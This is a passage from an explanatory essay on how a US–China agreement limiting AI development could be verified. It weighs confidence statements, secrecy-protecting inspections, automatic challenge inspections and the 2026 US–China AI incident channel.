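This is a problem for AI, because the most likely partners to an early agreement are the United States and China. If they followed precedent, they would inspect each other, and the accuser would judge its own accusation. They could set up an independent body instead, but it would still need tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites. It would also struggle to hire experts. The Uppsala researchers estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A body with too few experts would be more likely to misread innocent data and to miss clever cheating.

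Independence also does not oblige the accuser to listen, as the IAEA's experience over Iraq in 2003 showed.

### Stating how sure the accuser is

Intelligence agencies often attach a level of confidence to their judgements, and a treaty could require every accuser to do so. This would make it harder to exaggerate, as the American government did in 1987 when it called Soviet nuclear tests a "likely violation". But a confidence level can also mislead if the agency misjudges its sources, as the "high confidence" in Curveball's claims did in 2002.

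Accusers could instead publish the strength of the evidence separately from how likely they thought cheating was beforehand. For example, the chip-reading test is about 32 times as likely to flag chips that are training a model as chips doing anything else. After a flag, a reader who thinks one case in a hundred is hidden training would still think the accused is probably innocent, while a reader who starts at even odds would be almost sure of its guilt. The two could then see that they disagree about the accused's character and not about the measurement. No such figure exists for an informant's story, and an honest accuser would have to say so.

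Admitting uncertainty can also help a state that cheats. Governments reluctant to confront a violator could treat "moderate confidence" as an excuse to do nothing, much as many people dismissed the whole uranium accusation against North Korea in 2007.

### Making innocence cheap to prove

An innocent state that can open its data centres without losing secrets has little reason to refuse inspection, so a refusal is better evidence of cheating. Suppose one state in ten cheats, and inspections would expose valuable secrets, so 60 percent of honest states and 90 percent of cheats refuse them. A refusal then raises the probability of cheating only from 10 to 14 percent. If safer inspections cut refusals to 5 percent of honest states and 80 percent of cheats, a refusal raises it from 10 to 64 percent. Of the remedies discussed here, only inspections that protect secrets should reduce both false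 alarms and missed violations.

Nuclear inspectors have long worked under such restrictions. Host governments escort them and check their equipment. Inspectors count a missile's warheads under soft covers that conceal the design. Monitors stationed outside missile factories were not allowed in. The IAEA, in a report that Baker quotes, said nobody had substantiated a leak of confidential information from its inspections since 1970, though the agency was judging itself. Baker thinks secrecy concerns over AI would become manageable if engineers first developed ways to check chips without revealing what the chips compute. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors, which would examine a project and report whether it complies without revealing its secrets.

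Such methods could clear a guilty state if they concealed too much. A government could tamper with the equipment, or show inspectors a compliant data centre and train its forbidden model somewhere else. Inspections also raise the problem that the war exposed in Iran. They reveal to a rival where the important computers are, and a state that fears a strike under MAIM may not want to hand over a list of targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, but each could retaliate if the other attacked.

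### Inspections that no government has to request

The Uppsala researchers' proposal would take the decision to accuse out of governments' hands. A global network would monitor power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, and companies could volunteer data from their machines. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest facilities, and an anomaly in the data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection elsewhere.

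They want to solve what they call the "state-accusation bottleneck". States rarely demand a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector. A state that does ask may still fail, since under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to approve an on-site inspection. An automatic trigger would catch violators whom nobody dares to accuse. It would also make a false alarm less harmful, because no minister would have staked a reputation on it, and an inspection after a flag would carry no more stigma than a tax audit. Inspectors would be committed to following up every flag, which in O'Neill's model helps to deter cheating.

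The drawback would be more false alarms. The researchers leave open how sensitive the trigger should be, and the proposal depends heavily on that choice. The daily power-meter test described earlier would wrongly flag about 120 to 480 large data centres a year, which is manageable given that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. A test that was wrong 3 percent of the time, applied once a day at 1,000 data centres, would produce about 11,000 false alarms a year. Inspectors would soon start to ignore alarms or make only brief visits. A cheat could also set off harmless anomalies at other sites to keep inspectors busy.

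Some kinds of lawful work would set off the trigger every time, so the same companies might face repeated inspections and complain of harassment. The rules would need to let inspectors record an innocent pattern and stop flagging it, although a cheat might then try to copy that pattern. The Uppsala researchers expect such rules to need constant revision, because AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months.

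### The US–China channel

The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 is the closest current effort to any of these remedies. The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry described it similarly, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House gave no starting date, and the Greek site InfoCom noted that month that it was unclear which incidents the channel would cover and what each side would have to tell the other.

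*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, published by the Russian state news agency Sputnik on 11 November 2026, reported a speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that both leaders should quickly be told of an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

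The channel could make a government less likely to mistake an accident by AI agents for an attack. But a warning would help only if the other side believed it, and the researcher Christopher LaRoche has written that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A government could also report a real attack as an accident to gain time. The two sides would need to decide in advance what records a company must hand over to support its explanation.

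The channel's announced purpose is to report incidents, but the two governments could also use it to ask privately about a suspicious data centre if both agreed. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Bessent said the unwritten promise that Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen also means that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to Rediff. If both sides keep that promise, a person would have to decide on any major attack in response to a false alarm. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
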